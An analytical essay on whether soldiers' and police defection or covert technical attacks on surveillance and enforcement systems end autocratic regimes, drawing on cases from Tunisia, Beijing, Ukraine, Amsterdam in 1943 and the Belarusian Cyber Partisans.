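The main objection to all these estimates is that soldiers have good reason to join whichever side they expect to win. Dworschak's *Jumping on the Bandwagon* argues that when a ruler divides his security forces, the effect on their loyalty depends on why he did it. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, the ruler's reason affects which side soldiers think is likely to win, and so whether they defect.

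If soldiers think like this, they will defect most often in campaigns that were going to win anyway. In a regression, defection will then appear to cause successes that were due to the crowd, an economic crisis or the loss of a foreign patron. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their design cannot establish causality. Their data contain one observation per campaign, from its peak year, and do not show whether soldiers defected before or after the regime began to give way.

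Later studies get the order of events partly right. Croissant and colleagues record the army's first response, which comes before the ruler's exit but not before the army's guess about whether he would survive. Chin and colleagues start earlier, measuring the dictator's personal control on 1 January each year, so a protest later that year cannot have caused it. Their models also allow for lasting differences between regimes, and none of the 40 other factors they tested changed their finding on how often uprisings begin.

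The 40 endgames contain similar evidence. Where a ruler had chosen military leaders from his own ethnic group, sect, tribe or region, the army cracked down in 11 of 17 cases, compared with 8 of the other 23. Armies with a bad human-rights record cracked down in 14 of 25 cases, and the others in 5 of 15. Since recruitment and past abuses come before the crisis, they cannot be a reaction to it. The samples are small, and a ruler who chooses commanders this way may also be more ruthless or better prepared in other ways. Even so, these patterns would be surprising if soldiers only backed the likely winner.

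Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom?*, addresses the related problem that movements may choose nonviolence where they expect to win. Using 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006, he tries to correct for this with a country's fertility rate. He assumes that fertility affects whether a campaign is violent and has no other effect on whether it succeeds. The second assumption is doubtful, because fertility is linked to poverty and a young population, which could affect a regime's survival directly. His finding on timing is more useful here. Nonviolent campaigns do best early on, and both turnout and the chance of defection fall as months turn into years. A regime that keeps its forces together through the first wave has probably survived the most dangerous period.

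None of these studies gives the date of each refusal, which is the information this question most needs. In the example of the ten officers, when B is bold, A and B refuse while the ruler could still save himself, but J refuses only after nine colleagues have done so, by which time the ruler has lost. A data set that records only that the unit defected does not distinguish J's refusal, a symptom of collapse, from B's, which helped to cause it. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about the same uprising. The dispute is about how early the decisive refusals come, and only detailed histories can show that.

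### East Germany and Beijing in 1989

On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the police and troops assembled in the city did not fire. The Communist Party still controlled every institution, so the men who held back were not obviously joining the winning side. Nine days later the party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned. On 9 November guards in East Berlin, who faced a growing crowd and had no clear orders, opened the crossings in the Wall, and the regime fell within months.

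The order of events suggests that restraint came before the collapse and helped cause it. But Honecker was also losing Moscow's confidence, and a regime that can no longer count on its patron may be both less willing to shoot and less able to survive. Croissant and colleagues class the case as a loyalty shift because the army stayed in its barracks. Stephan and Chenoweth's stricter measure requires a breakdown in the execution of orders. By that measure, it is much less clear that anyone in uniform defected, because the orders never came.

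The first troops in Beijing also disobeyed early, while the party leadership was still firmly in place, so they were not simply abandoning a regime that was already losing. But Deng had other troops to send. When the army returned with tanks in June, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternizing with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined the opposition, and soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people. The regime survived, and Croissant and colleagues classify the case as repression.

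The refusals in Beijing occurred under a strong regime, which counts against the idea that refusals are only a symptom of weakness. But they also didn't end the regime. Refusal does that only when leaders run out of people who will obey, and China's leaders had the time and reserves to avoid that. The data on defection could also be biased, because people compiling it years later may remember a mutiny in a revolution that succeeded and forget a similar one in a revolution that failed. That would make defection look more effective than it is.

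### Tunisia in 2011

Tunisia is the best-documented case. Tunisian soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and posed for pictures with demonstrators, and Croissant and colleagues credit the army with inducing President Ben Ali to accept exile in Saudi Arabia. Gallopin instead places the decisive moment in the elite units that acted on one commander's misleading messages. In both accounts, armed men stopped protecting Ben Ali before he fled.

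The objection has some force here, because these units moved only once the regime's collapse looked imminent. But the soldiers brought the collapse about by acting on their belief that it was coming. If the commander had sent the opposite message, Ben Ali might have held on for at least a while.

Of the eight endgames that Croissant and colleagues list from 2011 to 2014, only Tunisia's had an army that shifted its loyalty without a coup. In the same wave of protest, the armies of Bahrain and Syria attacked the protesters, and both rulers were still in office a year later. Libya's and Yemen's forces also attacked protesters and their rulers fell, but Libya's fell after NATO intervened. Four countries are too few to prove anything, and they differed in more than their armies' behavior, but they fit the view that defection decides how quickly a ruler falls, and often whether he does.

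### Bangladesh in 2024 and Madagascar in 2025

In July 2024 the Bangladeshi government killed hundreds of people in a crackdown on youth-led protests. Outrage grew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August. Chenoweth and Cebul attribute her fall to the public's reaction and do not discuss the army. Press reports at the time, relying partly on unnamed officers, said that the army had refused to use force to impose her last curfew. If the reports were right, the crowd's persistence changed the soldiers' minds and their refusal ended her rule, much as in Tunis.

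Protests in Madagascar in 2025 over water and power cuts, among other grievances, began peacefully and became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. The army then removed President Andry Rajoelina in a coup and set up a military-led government. The army's defection and the president's fall were the same event, so they cannot be separated. It is uncertain whether the officers would have acted without the protests, but the timing suggests that they would not have.

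Both cases are too recent for the data sets to classify the two governments. Geddes and colleagues' list of regimes stops in 2010, Croissant and colleagues' in 2014, and the newest count of campaigns in 2020. If neither Hasina nor Rajoelina could have lost a fair election and left office, Madagascar looks like one autocratic regime replacing another. Bangladesh is harder to classify. Its provisional government began a major revision of the constitution, which could change who may rule, but a leader's flight followed by an interim government does not by itself meet the test.

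### Regimes that ended while their forces obeyed

Saddam's regime ended with the American invasion of 2003, after his favoured forces had stayed loyal for more than a decade. In Iraq's coup of 1958, only a few commanders had to change sides. Removing a leader from within the ruling circle usually changes less. After the Polish army and police suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, the party leadership removed its first secretary, Władysław Gomułka, but communist rule lasted almost two more decades.

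None of the studies discussed here attributes the end of a regime chiefly to leaks or sabotage. This is only limited evidence that such attacks are unimportant, because none of the studies recorded whether anyone leaked documents or disabled equipment, so they could not show either as a contributing cause. In Tunisia, for instance, leaked cables preceded the revolution, but armed units took the final step. All the data sets end before the campaigns in which hackers tried to provoke defection in Syria in 2024 and Iran in 2026.

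In an invasion or a coup, a group with its own armed force takes over at once. A foreign army does not need the regime's police to disobey, since it can defeat or disarm them, and coup plotters bring part of the regime's army with them. These cases suggest that an attack on AI enforcement systems would also have to let an armed group take over at once if soldiers did not defect.

### Defection and later democracy

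Twelve of the 15 endgames in which the army held back had a democracy in place five years later, while the coups usually led to a new dictator. But in half of the 14 countries where the army held back, officers secured significant privileges for themselves in return during the transition. Argentina and the Philippines then went through a series of attempted coups and mutinies.

In a *Journal of Peace Research* study of nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013, Sean Paul Ashley of the University of Maryland found that security-force defection made later coups and civil wars significantly more likely and the new regimes less democratic. Defectors have the weapons, the opportunity and often the motive to interfere again.

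This seems to contradict the 12 out of 15, but the two studies make different comparisons. Croissant and colleagues compare armies that held back with armies that attacked, and many of the armies that attacked kept a dictatorship in place. Ashley compares revolutions in which security forces defected with revolutions in which they did not. If civilians can bring about a revolution without the army's help, they have less reason to fear its return. The kind of defection may matter as well, because an army learns to remove governments by staging a coup but not by staying in its barracks.

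Egypt is the usual warning against relying on the army's defection. The army abandoned Mubarak in 2011 but took power back two years later, and Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who led the second coup, became president in 2014. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* criticizes the protesters for colluding too closely with the security forces, and advises movements to win over several elite groups, not just the army.

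## What attacks on enforcement systems can do

Opponents who cannot win over a ruler's soldiers or officials may still be able to subvert the systems those people use, by leaking information from them or by disabling, manipulating or hijacking them. Some scholars use "subversion" much more broadly. Rid (2012), in *Subversion and Stewardship*, applies the word to any deliberate attempt to undermine an established authority, which would include a protest movement that works in the open.

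Technical subversion has to stay hidden at least until it takes effect. A crowd that pulls down surveillance equipment, as protesters in Hong Kong did in 2019, is committing open sabotage, and the police know at once what they have lost. People who use software to get around a censor are not attacking the censorship system, which still works on everybody else. An operator who declines to run a search on a protester is shirking, which is a form of defection even though it involves a computer system.

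Insiders make it harder to separate technical subversion from defection. A clerk who secretly copies a police database is doing both. Stuxnet, the computer virus discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, had to reach machines with no internet connection, so the attackers relied on people on site to carry it in. If an attack needs a disloyal insider, its success does not show that technical subversion works while a regime's people stay loyal. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an insider helped.

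### Five kinds of effect

| Effect | What the ruler loses | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing secrets | The confidentiality of files, informers' names or officials' conduct | For good, although the system keeps working |
| Stopping a system | The ability to search, identify or censor with it | Until engineers restore it, which may take hours, or much longer if they have no backups |
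| Making it give wrong results | Accurate information, and later his staff's trust in the system | Until somebody notices, and then until they have checked the records |
| Using it to watch its owners | The secrecy of his own movements and plans | Until he discovers the intrusion, possibly years later |
| Taking over its channels to speak to the public | Sole control of what official sources tell people | Usually minutes or hours |

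Attacks directly reduce what the police can do only if they stop a system or corrupt its results. Wrong results may do more damage than an outage, because staff go on acting on them. Removing dissidents' names from a watch list protects them without anyone noticing, but adding names at random gets innocent people arrested.

The other three effects depend on what people do with information. Hackers in Belarus published police records, but the police still had their copies. Such a leak hurts a ruler if informers stop informing, officials resign or citizens become angry enough to protest. Access to a regime's cameras, which attackers reportedly had in Tehran, helps someone who can already strike the people on camera. A hijacked broadcast lasts a few minutes, but if officers were already wondering what their colleagues would do, it could conceivably work like the misleading messages that swayed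 Tunisia's elite units in 2011.

### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has made the most systematic case that such attacks achieve little. His *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) treats hacking as a new form of the old practice of subversion. Hackers secretly exploit flaws in someone else's computers and turn them against their owner, as spies do with institutions. In principle, this is a cheap alternative to war, because the victim's own equipment does the damage. *Subversion, cyber operations, and reverse structural power in world politics* calls this a reversal of structural power, meaning that the attacker uses the advantages a system gives its owner against the owner. So the more powerful a regime's surveillance is, the more an attacker can turn against it.

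Depending on someone else's system has a price. The attacker must find a weakness in something other people designed, exploit it without detection, gain control, and keep control until the system produces the effect he wants. If the owner notices too early, he can arrest the spy, or delete the virus and close the gap. Maschmeyer argues that these demands limit three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of preparation to the effect. Learning how an unfamiliar system works can take months or years.
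- Intensity combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches. An attacker can only affect what the system controls, and somebody is more likely to notice him as his access grows.
- Control covers both the system and the consequences. An attacker knows only parts of the system, and it may respond in ways he did not expect.

Improving an attack's speed, severity or control tends to make the other two worse, and an attacker can maximize at most two of them at once. If he hurries, he has less time to learn the system, so he makes mistakes or settles for a smaller target. If he wants a severe effect that goes exactly as planned, preparation becomes extremely slow. Stuxnet took up to five years to develop, and it still spread far beyond the enrichment plant, which led a Belarusian antivirus firm to discover it. Maschmeyer concludes that hacking is usually too slow, too weak or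 too unreliable to serve a political goal, unless attackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky.

Uprisings tend to surprise everyone, so an attacker who starts work when the crowds appear will probably be too late to help them. If he prepares beforehand, the attack might take effect within seconds, but he would have to keep his access secret until a day he cannot predict.

### Manipulation, erosion and overthrow

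In *A new and better quiet option?*, Maschmeyer identifies three strategies that states have pursued through subversion and asks which of them hacking can serve. Manipulation secretly changes a government's policy, from inside or through public opinion. Erosion weakens an adversary slowly by sabotaging its economy and institutions and undermining public trust. Overthrow replaces the government, usually by finding and supporting people who will do it.

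Spies can pursue the first strategy in ways that hackers cannot. Günter Guillaume, an East German agent, became one of the closest advisers of the West German chancellor Willy Brandt in the 1970s. A hacker can read an adviser's messages or forge one, but he has no personal relationship with the chancellor, so he has to rely mainly on swaying the public. Maschmeyer points out that this works less well the less a government answers to its public. Autocracies are therefore poor targets, although a hacker can also try to sway a ruler's officers, who can remove him without an election.

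Overthrow depends even more on people. Opposition groups may need money, training and sometimes weapons, and somebody has to take office. Maschmeyer thinks hacking could help by turning opinion against a regime, but he rules out overthrow by hacking alone "as long as computers are not in charge of government". That conclusion depends on how governments work now. If software made many of the decisions that officials currently make, an attacker who controlled it might have about as much influence as Guillaume had, or more.

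The remaining option is erosion, in which hackers have disrupted power supplies, businesses and public offices. Maschmeyer expects little even from this. He thinks only the largest intelligence agencies have the skilled people to sustain such a campaign, which would exclude most exiles and dissidents. Erosion also suits a long rivalry between states better than an attempt to bring down a ruler, who may be able to govern a weakened country for decades.

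### Prague in 1968

*Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power* (Martin 2024), a review of Maschmeyer's book *Subversion*, describes his example from before the digital age, the Soviet response to the Prague Spring reforms of Czechoslovakia's communist leader, Alexander Dubček. The Soviets first tried to avoid an invasion by using covert pressure and infiltration. The campaign was fast and intense, but they could not control its results. It neither removed Dubček nor changed his course, and the Soviets then sent in tanks.

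Subversion worked once the invasion of Czechoslovakia had begun. The Czechoslovak defence minister, who sided with Moscow, ordered the army not to resist. General Mayorov, who commanded the invading forces, later said that Czechoslovakia's army had not anticipated the invasion because President Ludvík Svoboda, its commander-in-chief, was "our man". Mayorov was boasting about an easy victory, so he is not an ideal witness, but the order not to resist fits his account.

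The case supports Maschmeyer's view that covert methods alone tend to fail. The order matters more for whether attacks can substitute for defection, because it was an act of defection by a senior insider, and it was useful only because a foreign army had arrived. The Soviets were also trying to discipline a communist regime rather than end one, so their failure is only indirect evidence about regimes whose own citizens want them gone.

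### Ukraine since 2014

Most of Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Ukraine, where he interviewed 23 experts and witnesses in 2018. He examined five disruptive operations attributed to Russian state hackers. Investigators attribute four of them to Sandworm, a group they link to Russian military intelligence. Russia has not acknowledged any of the five operations.

| Target or name | Preparation | Effect | Duration |
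|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers failed four days before a presidential election | A few hours to 20 hours, depending on the witness |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost electricity | 6 hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | A substation shut down around midnight | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries | Destroyed data permanently |
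| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Hit about 200 targets, most of them in Russia | Temporary |

The election went ahead because the commission had backups. Electricity came back quickly because staff switched the equipment to manual control, and they were faster in 2016 because they had learned from the attack the year before. The attackers spent 31 months preparing the 2016 outage, which lasted little more than an hour. It might have lasted for days if they had not made an elementary error. It might also have lasted longer if the staff had been in no hurry to end it. An attack that succeeds only if staff like these are absent or indifferent depends on a form of defection.

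NotPetya is the exception. It reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about half a per cent. But forensic evidence suggests that its makers underestimated how far it would spread, and it damaged companies in Russia too. Western governments responded with sanctions, and Ukraine kept its pro-European course. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Maschmeyer argues that NotPetya had strategic impact but that losing control of it reduced its strategic value. The makers of BadRabbit, a successor to NotPetya, took more care to contain it, and it achieved almost nothing.

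*Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (Maschmeyer 2022) also covers Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Sandworm tried to disrupt the power grid again, this time with little preparation, and defenders found the intrusion before it had any effect. An attack on the satellite company Viasat succeeded just as the invasion began. A Ukrainian official spoke of a huge loss of communications, but a source told Maschmeyer there was no evidence that it affected military operations. Martin reports that other experts strongly disagree. Either way, the attack was part of an invasion, not a replacement for one.

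Maschmeyer's five cases fit his theory well, but they test it less independently than they appear to. He counts an operation's failure to produce its effect, or the victim's quick reversal of it, as a sign of weak control. An operation that achieved little will therefore tend to score badly on control, whatever the reason. He also acknowledges that none of the five cases tested what happens when an attacker increases speed alone.

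A more important limitation is that Ukraine held competitive elections and many Ukrainians were willing to defend their state against Russia. Their trust in the government rose during the years of Russian subversion. In an autocracy, people who hate their rulers might welcome an attack on the secret police, and some of the police staff might be slow to repair the damage. The evidence on how long engineers take to restore a system should apply to an autocracy better than the evidence on how the public reacts.

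### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, finds the trilemma convincing but thinks it proves less than Maschmeyer claims. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he points out that bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control, as did the man who hacked Citibank in 1994 to steal $10 million. Finding these trade-offs in cyber operations therefore doesn't show that the operations are subversion. This seems right, but anyone attacking an enforcement system still faces the trade-offs, whether or not the attack counts as subversion.

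Healey also wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers choose how much of it they need. For example, the Chinese intelligence teams that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers made little effort to hide. Dissidents may care even less about being identified, particularly if they are abroad and want the credit. But they still need to stay unnoticed until the attack takes effect. Maschmeyer makes much the same point in the 2022 article.

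A better objection is that Maschmeyer looks at too few attacks that hit many targets at once. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organizations through one supplier and exploited over a hundred of them. If dozens of police forces bought the same software, one attack might reach all of them. Healey notes that the two operations with the largest effects, NotPetya and Viasat, were both of this type. They were also the two that caused extensive damage outside their targets. An attacker trying to win over a population would have reason to avoid such damage, especially if the same software ran hospitals or paid pensions. Reading the files of many organizations, as in SolarWinds, is easier to contain than disabling their systems.

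Healey thinks many small operations might together achieve something that none achieves alone. Maschmeyer had already argued that operations with no measurable individual value were unlikely to have much combined value, but that does not follow, since effects too small to measure individually can add up. His better argument is that Russia went to war, which suggests that years of subversion had not achieved Russia's aims. Martin accepts this but considers Crimea the great exception. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with local proxies and unmarked troops, and Maschmeyer finds no evidence that hacking contributed.

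On politics, Healey suggests that states may have been holding back. The invasion of Ukraine is some evidence against this, because Russia had few reasons for restraint by then and its attack on the power grid still failed. His case on technology is stronger. Connected devices give attackers more physical equipment to reach, and Healey expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because few organizations can afford the best defences. Maschmeyer thinks AI will also improve detection. He wrote in 2021 and Healey replied in 2022, before AI systems could carry out much of an intrusion themselves. This new ability could shorten the months of preparation on which Maschmeyer's argument relies, so his figures from Ukraine may overstate how long an attack takes now. They are still useful for understanding recovery, which in Ukraine depended on backups and on people who knew how to work without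 the computers.

### How often covert attempts to change regimes succeed

Martin mainly criticises Maschmeyer's book for leaving out American covert action during the Cold War, which many people would say often overthrew governments. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and six overt US attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, according to Grauer in *Roundtable 13-3*, a discussion of O'Rourke's book (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021). Only 39 per cent of the covert attempts, about 25, replaced the leader.

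Even this figure is probably too high as a guide to ending autocracies. It counts replaced leaders, and regimes often survive a leader's exit. The United States was also most likely to succeed against weak democratic allies, and a hostile police state is neither democratic nor an ally. According to O'Rourke, American leaders attempted regime change only where they saw a plausible domestic alternative to the government, so the count mostly leaves out countries where nobody was available to take over.

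The methods in O'Rourke's cases include assassinations, coups and secret aid to dissidents, and War on the Rocks adds interference in elections. In Iran in 1953, the CIA first tried to turn powerful insiders against Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. When that failed, it used its network of agents and local groups to start a revolt, which drove him from office. In Guatemala the next year, it trained a rebel force to remove President Jacobo Árbenz. Neither operation consisted of an attack on equipment.

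There is therefore no success rate for purely technical attempts. The Cold War figures suggest a low starting estimate, because roughly three in five attempts failed even with money, agents and people ready to govern. An attempt without those people lacks what mattered most in the Cold War attempts. Attackers today may be able to try more often at less cost, which would raise the chance that one attempt succeeds, but repeated attempts also warn the target.

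The harm that followed failed attempts fell mostly on people in the target countries. O'Rourke found that most of the operations did not stay secret. Grauer reports that governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to enter a militarized dispute with the United States over the next decade. The target countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards, especially where the government survived. The United States may have chosen countries that were already unstable, so the attempts may not have caused all of this violence.

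### The Amsterdam registry

Unlike the attacks in Ukraine, an attack in German-occupied Amsterdam on 27 March 1943 targeted a system for finding and arresting people. The city's population registry held cards on some 800,000 residents, which officials could use to check whether an identity card was genuine. This endangered Jews and resistance members living on forged papers. A resistance group that included the artist Willem Arondeus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen entered the building in disguise at night and set the records on fire. The attack was covert until the fire, so it falls on the border between technical subversion and open sabotage.

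The fire is usually estimated to have destroyed about 15 per cent of the records. By most accounts, the loss would have been smaller if sympathetic firemen had not arrived late and soaked the files with more water than necessary. Some of the surviving records were damaged, but the authorities could replace part of the loss from duplicate identity-card records in The Hague. They had also made Jews register separately in 1941, so the deportations did not depend on the records in this building.

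Somebody betrayed the group within days. The Germans shot twelve of its members, including Arondeus, on 1 July 1943. Van der Veen escaped, but the Germans caught and shot him the following year. Deportations from Amsterdam continued until the autumn of 1943, and the occupation lasted until 1945. British aircraft bombed the records in The Hague in April 1944, killing about sixty people, most of them registry staff.

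The attack probably saved lives, though nobody knows how many, because a missing card could make a forged one impossible to disprove. It did not noticeably weaken the occupiers' hold on the city. The regime kept most of its data and had copies of some of the rest, and its police could search houses without a card index. The firemen also helped by deliberately doing their job badly. They were public employees, so even this attack on paper records owed some of its effect to defection.

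### Compared with defection

The NotPetya malware spread with no further help from its makers, but it gave no official a reason to disobey. Refusals among officers can also spread, because each one makes the next safer. A leak or a hijacked broadcast might start this process if it showed officers that their colleagues were wavering, and the refusals would then spread without further attacks. A ruler can repair a system that has stopped but cannot take back a leak, though he usually still has the system it came from.

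Attacks also differ in how easily a ruler can explain them away. The 2016 blackout in Kyiv got little coverage in Ukraine's own media, and a government that controlled the press could have called it a technical fault. Leaked recordings of officials' voices would be harder to dismiss, though the government could claim they were forged. Everyone watching sees a hijacked broadcast, but they can't tell from it whether anyone inside the regime was involved.

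None of the five kinds of attack provides people who can govern, as defection can. In Prague the Soviet army took control, and in Guatemala the CIA had trained rebels beforehand. An attacker who shut down a police network for a month would still need people whom the police would obey once the network was restored.

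## Exposure and hardening: what regimes do after an attack

Exposure is the harm a leak does to a ruler. It can damage his reputation, reveal secrets such as his informers' names, and put his officers at risk of sanctions, prosecution or revenge. Hardening is what a regime does after an attack to make the next one less likely to succeed or less damaging. It includes backups, tighter access to files, masks for policemen, loyalty checks, and prison for people who leak information.

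A ruler normally hardens his systems only where he expects the benefits to outweigh the expense and disruption, so hardening makes up for some of the damage from exposure. The attack still weakens him overall if the lasting damage exceeds his net gain from hardening. This is more likely when he cannot replace what he lost. For example, a police force can change leaked passwords in an afternoon, but officers whose faces were leaked remain identifiable. It is also more likely when people are ready to act on a leak before he adapts, or when hardening is so expensive or disruptive that he gains little from it.

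Belarus is the best place to look at this, because the same hackers have been attacking the same regime since 2020.

### The uprising that failed

Alexander Lukashenko, president of Belarus since 1994, claimed a landslide in the election of 9 August 2020, and the largest protests in the country's modern history followed. The authorities detained more than 35,000 people, according to The Record's *How Belarusian hacktivists are using digital tools to fight back*. By the following spring, only local protests remained.

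*Why the 2020 Belarusian Protests Failed to Oust Lukashenka* (Way and Tolvin, 2023) compares Belarus with Ukraine. In the 1990s, Lukashenko built economic and coercive institutions that made opposition risky and kept business money away from his challengers. Belarus also lacked the strong national identity that motivated Ukraine's activists and helped them control local government. Mudrov (2021), an academic working inside Belarus, thinks the protesters underestimated Lukashenko's support and included too few industrial and farm workers. He also stresses that the police and military stayed loyal.

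Lukashenko paid for that loyalty. *Lukashenka's last line of defence* (2021), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, puts spending on internal security at $1.1 billion a year in 2019 and 2020, twice the defence budget. It rose to $1.3 billion for 2021 despite a growing deficit. Lukashenko also gave officers a legal guarantee of impunity and promoted men who had taken part in the violence. He publicly asked Russia for help from its forces if needed, and President Vladimir Putin agreed. The hackers were therefore trying to weaken a security apparatus that had just won and had more money and a powerful ally.

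### The hackers and the former policemen

The Cyber Partisans began in 2020 as a few anonymous technology workers, most of them outside Belarus, who taught themselves hacking. Their spokeswoman, Yuliana Shemetovets, lives in the United States and says she does not know the members' names. Most of what is known about their operations therefore comes from the group itself. However, journalists have used some of the data. Bellingcat, an investigative group, used border records the hackers obtained in 2021 to expose a Russian spy who had posed as a Latin American jewellery maker.

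In 2021 the group said it had taken a database with the work history of every police officer and another with the passport details of every citizen. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher 2022) reports that the stolen material also included lists of alleged informers, footage from police drones and detention centres, and recordings from the government's own wiretaps. Current Time, a Russian-language broadcaster, reported a Ukrainian hacker's claim that the passport records contained special notes on security staff, and that the leak had left those staff "completely compromised". On state television, the head of the KGB, Belarus's security service, partly confirmed the losses by acknowledging hacker attacks on personal data, which he blamed on foreign special services.

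The hackers relied on defectors to make use of these files. Former investigators, police officers and prosecutors founded BYPOL, short for Belarus Police, after an October 2020 meeting with Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, Lukashenko's exiled challenger. Its members knew how the regime worked from inside, and Gallagher reports that they helped analyse, authenticate and distribute what the hackers stole. Aliaksandr Azarau, a former lieutenant colonel in the Minsk police, said BYPOL had used 10 million passport and driving-licence photos to build a facial recognition system for identifying spies and violent officers.

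BYPOL also had sources among serving officers. It published two videos from riot policemen's chest cameras, and its co-founder Andrey Astapovich told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that hundreds of officers were sending material. Nobody could check that number, but if it was even roughly right, BYPOL had more insiders than the Cyber Partisans had hackers, who made up about ten of the group's roughly 60 members by 2022. The Belarusian leaks therefore came from both hacking and small-scale defection, and their results overstate what hackers could do against a wholly loyal police force.

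### Whether naming officers made them resign

On 19 September 2020 the opposition channel Nexta published the names, birth dates, units and ranks of 1,003 police officers and threatened to publish more if arrests continued. RFE/RL's *Hackers Leak Personal Data Of 1,000 Belarusian Police Officers* reports that an Interior Ministry spokeswoman replied that the government could identify and prosecute most of those responsible for the leak. Nexta removed officers who confirmed that they had resigned. *Belarus Warning Update* (Barros 2020), written for the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Nexta had removed five by the next day, or about one in 200. A count made that early misses anyone who took longer to decide.

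*More Than Two Thousand Employees Dismissed From Ministry Of Internal Affairs* (2021), published by the opposition site Charter 97, gives figures for a longer period from a document that BYPOL circulated and described as internal to the ministry. From July to September 2020, 1,074 people left the ministry, roughly double the quarterly rate in the first half of the year, when 1,017 left. But the ministry had 46,128 certified staff, not counting civilians and conscripts, so only about 2.3 per cent of them left in the worst quarter.

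The ministry called the claim that a thousand officers had resigned fake. Interfax's *Belarusian police dismiss claims that 1,000 staff members resigned* reports its spokeswoman as saying that there were over 400 fewer departures in 2020 than in 2019. Both figures could be true if departures were high in 2019. Neither is evidence that the police force was collapsing.

Nexta's list came out less than two weeks before the quarter ended, so most of those 1,074 people had probably left before it appeared. iSANS's *The situation in law enforcement agencies of Belarus* dates the first resignations to the election campaign, when Lukashenko used the security agencies to keep rivals off the ballot. Azarau says he quit because he saw fraud and heard commanders order attacks on peaceful protesters. Officers like him knew what their colleagues were doing without hackers exposing it.

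Exposure hurt the officers who were identified. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *For He Will Kill You with His Horrible Sight* describes landlords ending their leases, businesses refusing to serve them, and relatives struggling to find work. Many had to move to other cities. Whether this makes an officer resign depends on what he has already done. Mark Galeotti, a scholar of Russian security services, discusses the problem in *Security forces are Lukashenko's strong right arm and Achilles heel*, written in late 2020. Naming officers can persuade the less committed to leave, and some did resign or publicly promise to take no part in repression. But a riot policeman who expects prosecution if the regime falls has a reason to fight harder for it. One defector quoted an officer of OMON, the riot police, as saying that he and his colleagues understood everything but had "already done so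 much that there is no turning back".

Threatening to name an officer may therefore work better than naming him. Before publication he can still protect himself by leaving. Afterwards much of the harm has been done, and only the regime offers him protection. Nexta tried to preserve the incentive to leave by removing the names of officers who resigned, but it could not remove them from copies that other people had saved. One of the most effective threats of exposure in Belarus may have been a September 2020 YouTube video claiming that artificial intelligence could identify policemen through their balaclavas. According to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's account, the video caused panic in the security forces and led some to quit, although its maker later confessed that the software did not exist.

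Galeotti cites a former investigator's estimate that at least 350 officers had resigned in protest, mainly from the regular police rather than the riot units. Tsikhanouskaya told RFE/RL that she saw "no obvious tendency" toward desertion. She said she had received hundreds of messages from officials who wanted to leave but stayed and kept quiet because the authorities took revenge on everyone who quit. A leak would have to persuade these officials to leave. It might show them that the regime had committed crimes, but most of them already knew that. They needed to know how many colleagues would leave with them.

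### The railway

In January 2022, as Russian troops moved into Belarus before invading Ukraine, the Cyber Partisans locked files on the state railway's computers. The group offered to unlock the files if the troops left and the government released certain political prisoners. Ticket sales broke down, and employees reported that trains stopped in several cities. The government met neither demand.

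The group regards the attack as a success because it disrupted Russian weapons supplies. Sergei Voitehowich, a former railway employee who works with dissident colleagues, told Gallagher that the attack did not stop Russia's operations. He thought the hacking, combined with BYPOL's physical sabotage, disrupted the transport of Russian equipment for a week in March. He estimated that the railway had repaired about 90 per cent of its systems by the summer. Nobody could verify these claims independently, but the railway announced in March that it was opening 50 more ticket offices while it restored its systems.

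The damage lasted much longer than Ukraine's blackouts but had little effect on Lukashenko's rule. Because a railway is not an enforcement system, the damage mostly affected passengers and the Russian army, and the police could still arrest people. In April the government announced the arrest of four men it suspected of sabotaging train equipment and showed them lying badly injured on the ground. It said it had shot them for resisting.

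### Masks, moles and prison

The regime put more visible effort into hiding and protecting its personnel than into securing its computers. Riot police in the city of Brest took off their name tags the day after Nexta published its list. State media began to blur officers' faces or photograph officers from behind. Policemen now testify in court under aliases, sometimes by video link, wearing balaclavas and with their voices altered. Courts have moved some trials to other towns so that witnesses do not meet their neighbours. The Cyber Partisans released their own face-recognition bot in April 2023 and withdrew it a few months later without explanation. Outsiders had already debunked BYPOL's claim that its software could recognise faces behind masks.

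*In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka* (Kirichenko, 2025) reports Shemetovets saying that the regime's computer security had improved only slightly, because it lacked skilled staff and struggled to obtain the technology. She has an interest in saying so, but the Cyber Partisans' operations are consistent with her claim. In April 2024 the group claimed to have downloaded the files of more than 8,600 KGB staff, and it launched a bot to identify them from photographs. Risky Biz News' *Cyber Partisans hack Belarus KGB* (2024) describes them as "current and former" employees, so the number still working there is smaller. The group said the intrusion began the previous autumn and went unnoticed for months. The best outside evidence for some kind of intrusion is that the KGB's website went into maintenance in early 2024 and was still under maintenance in late April.

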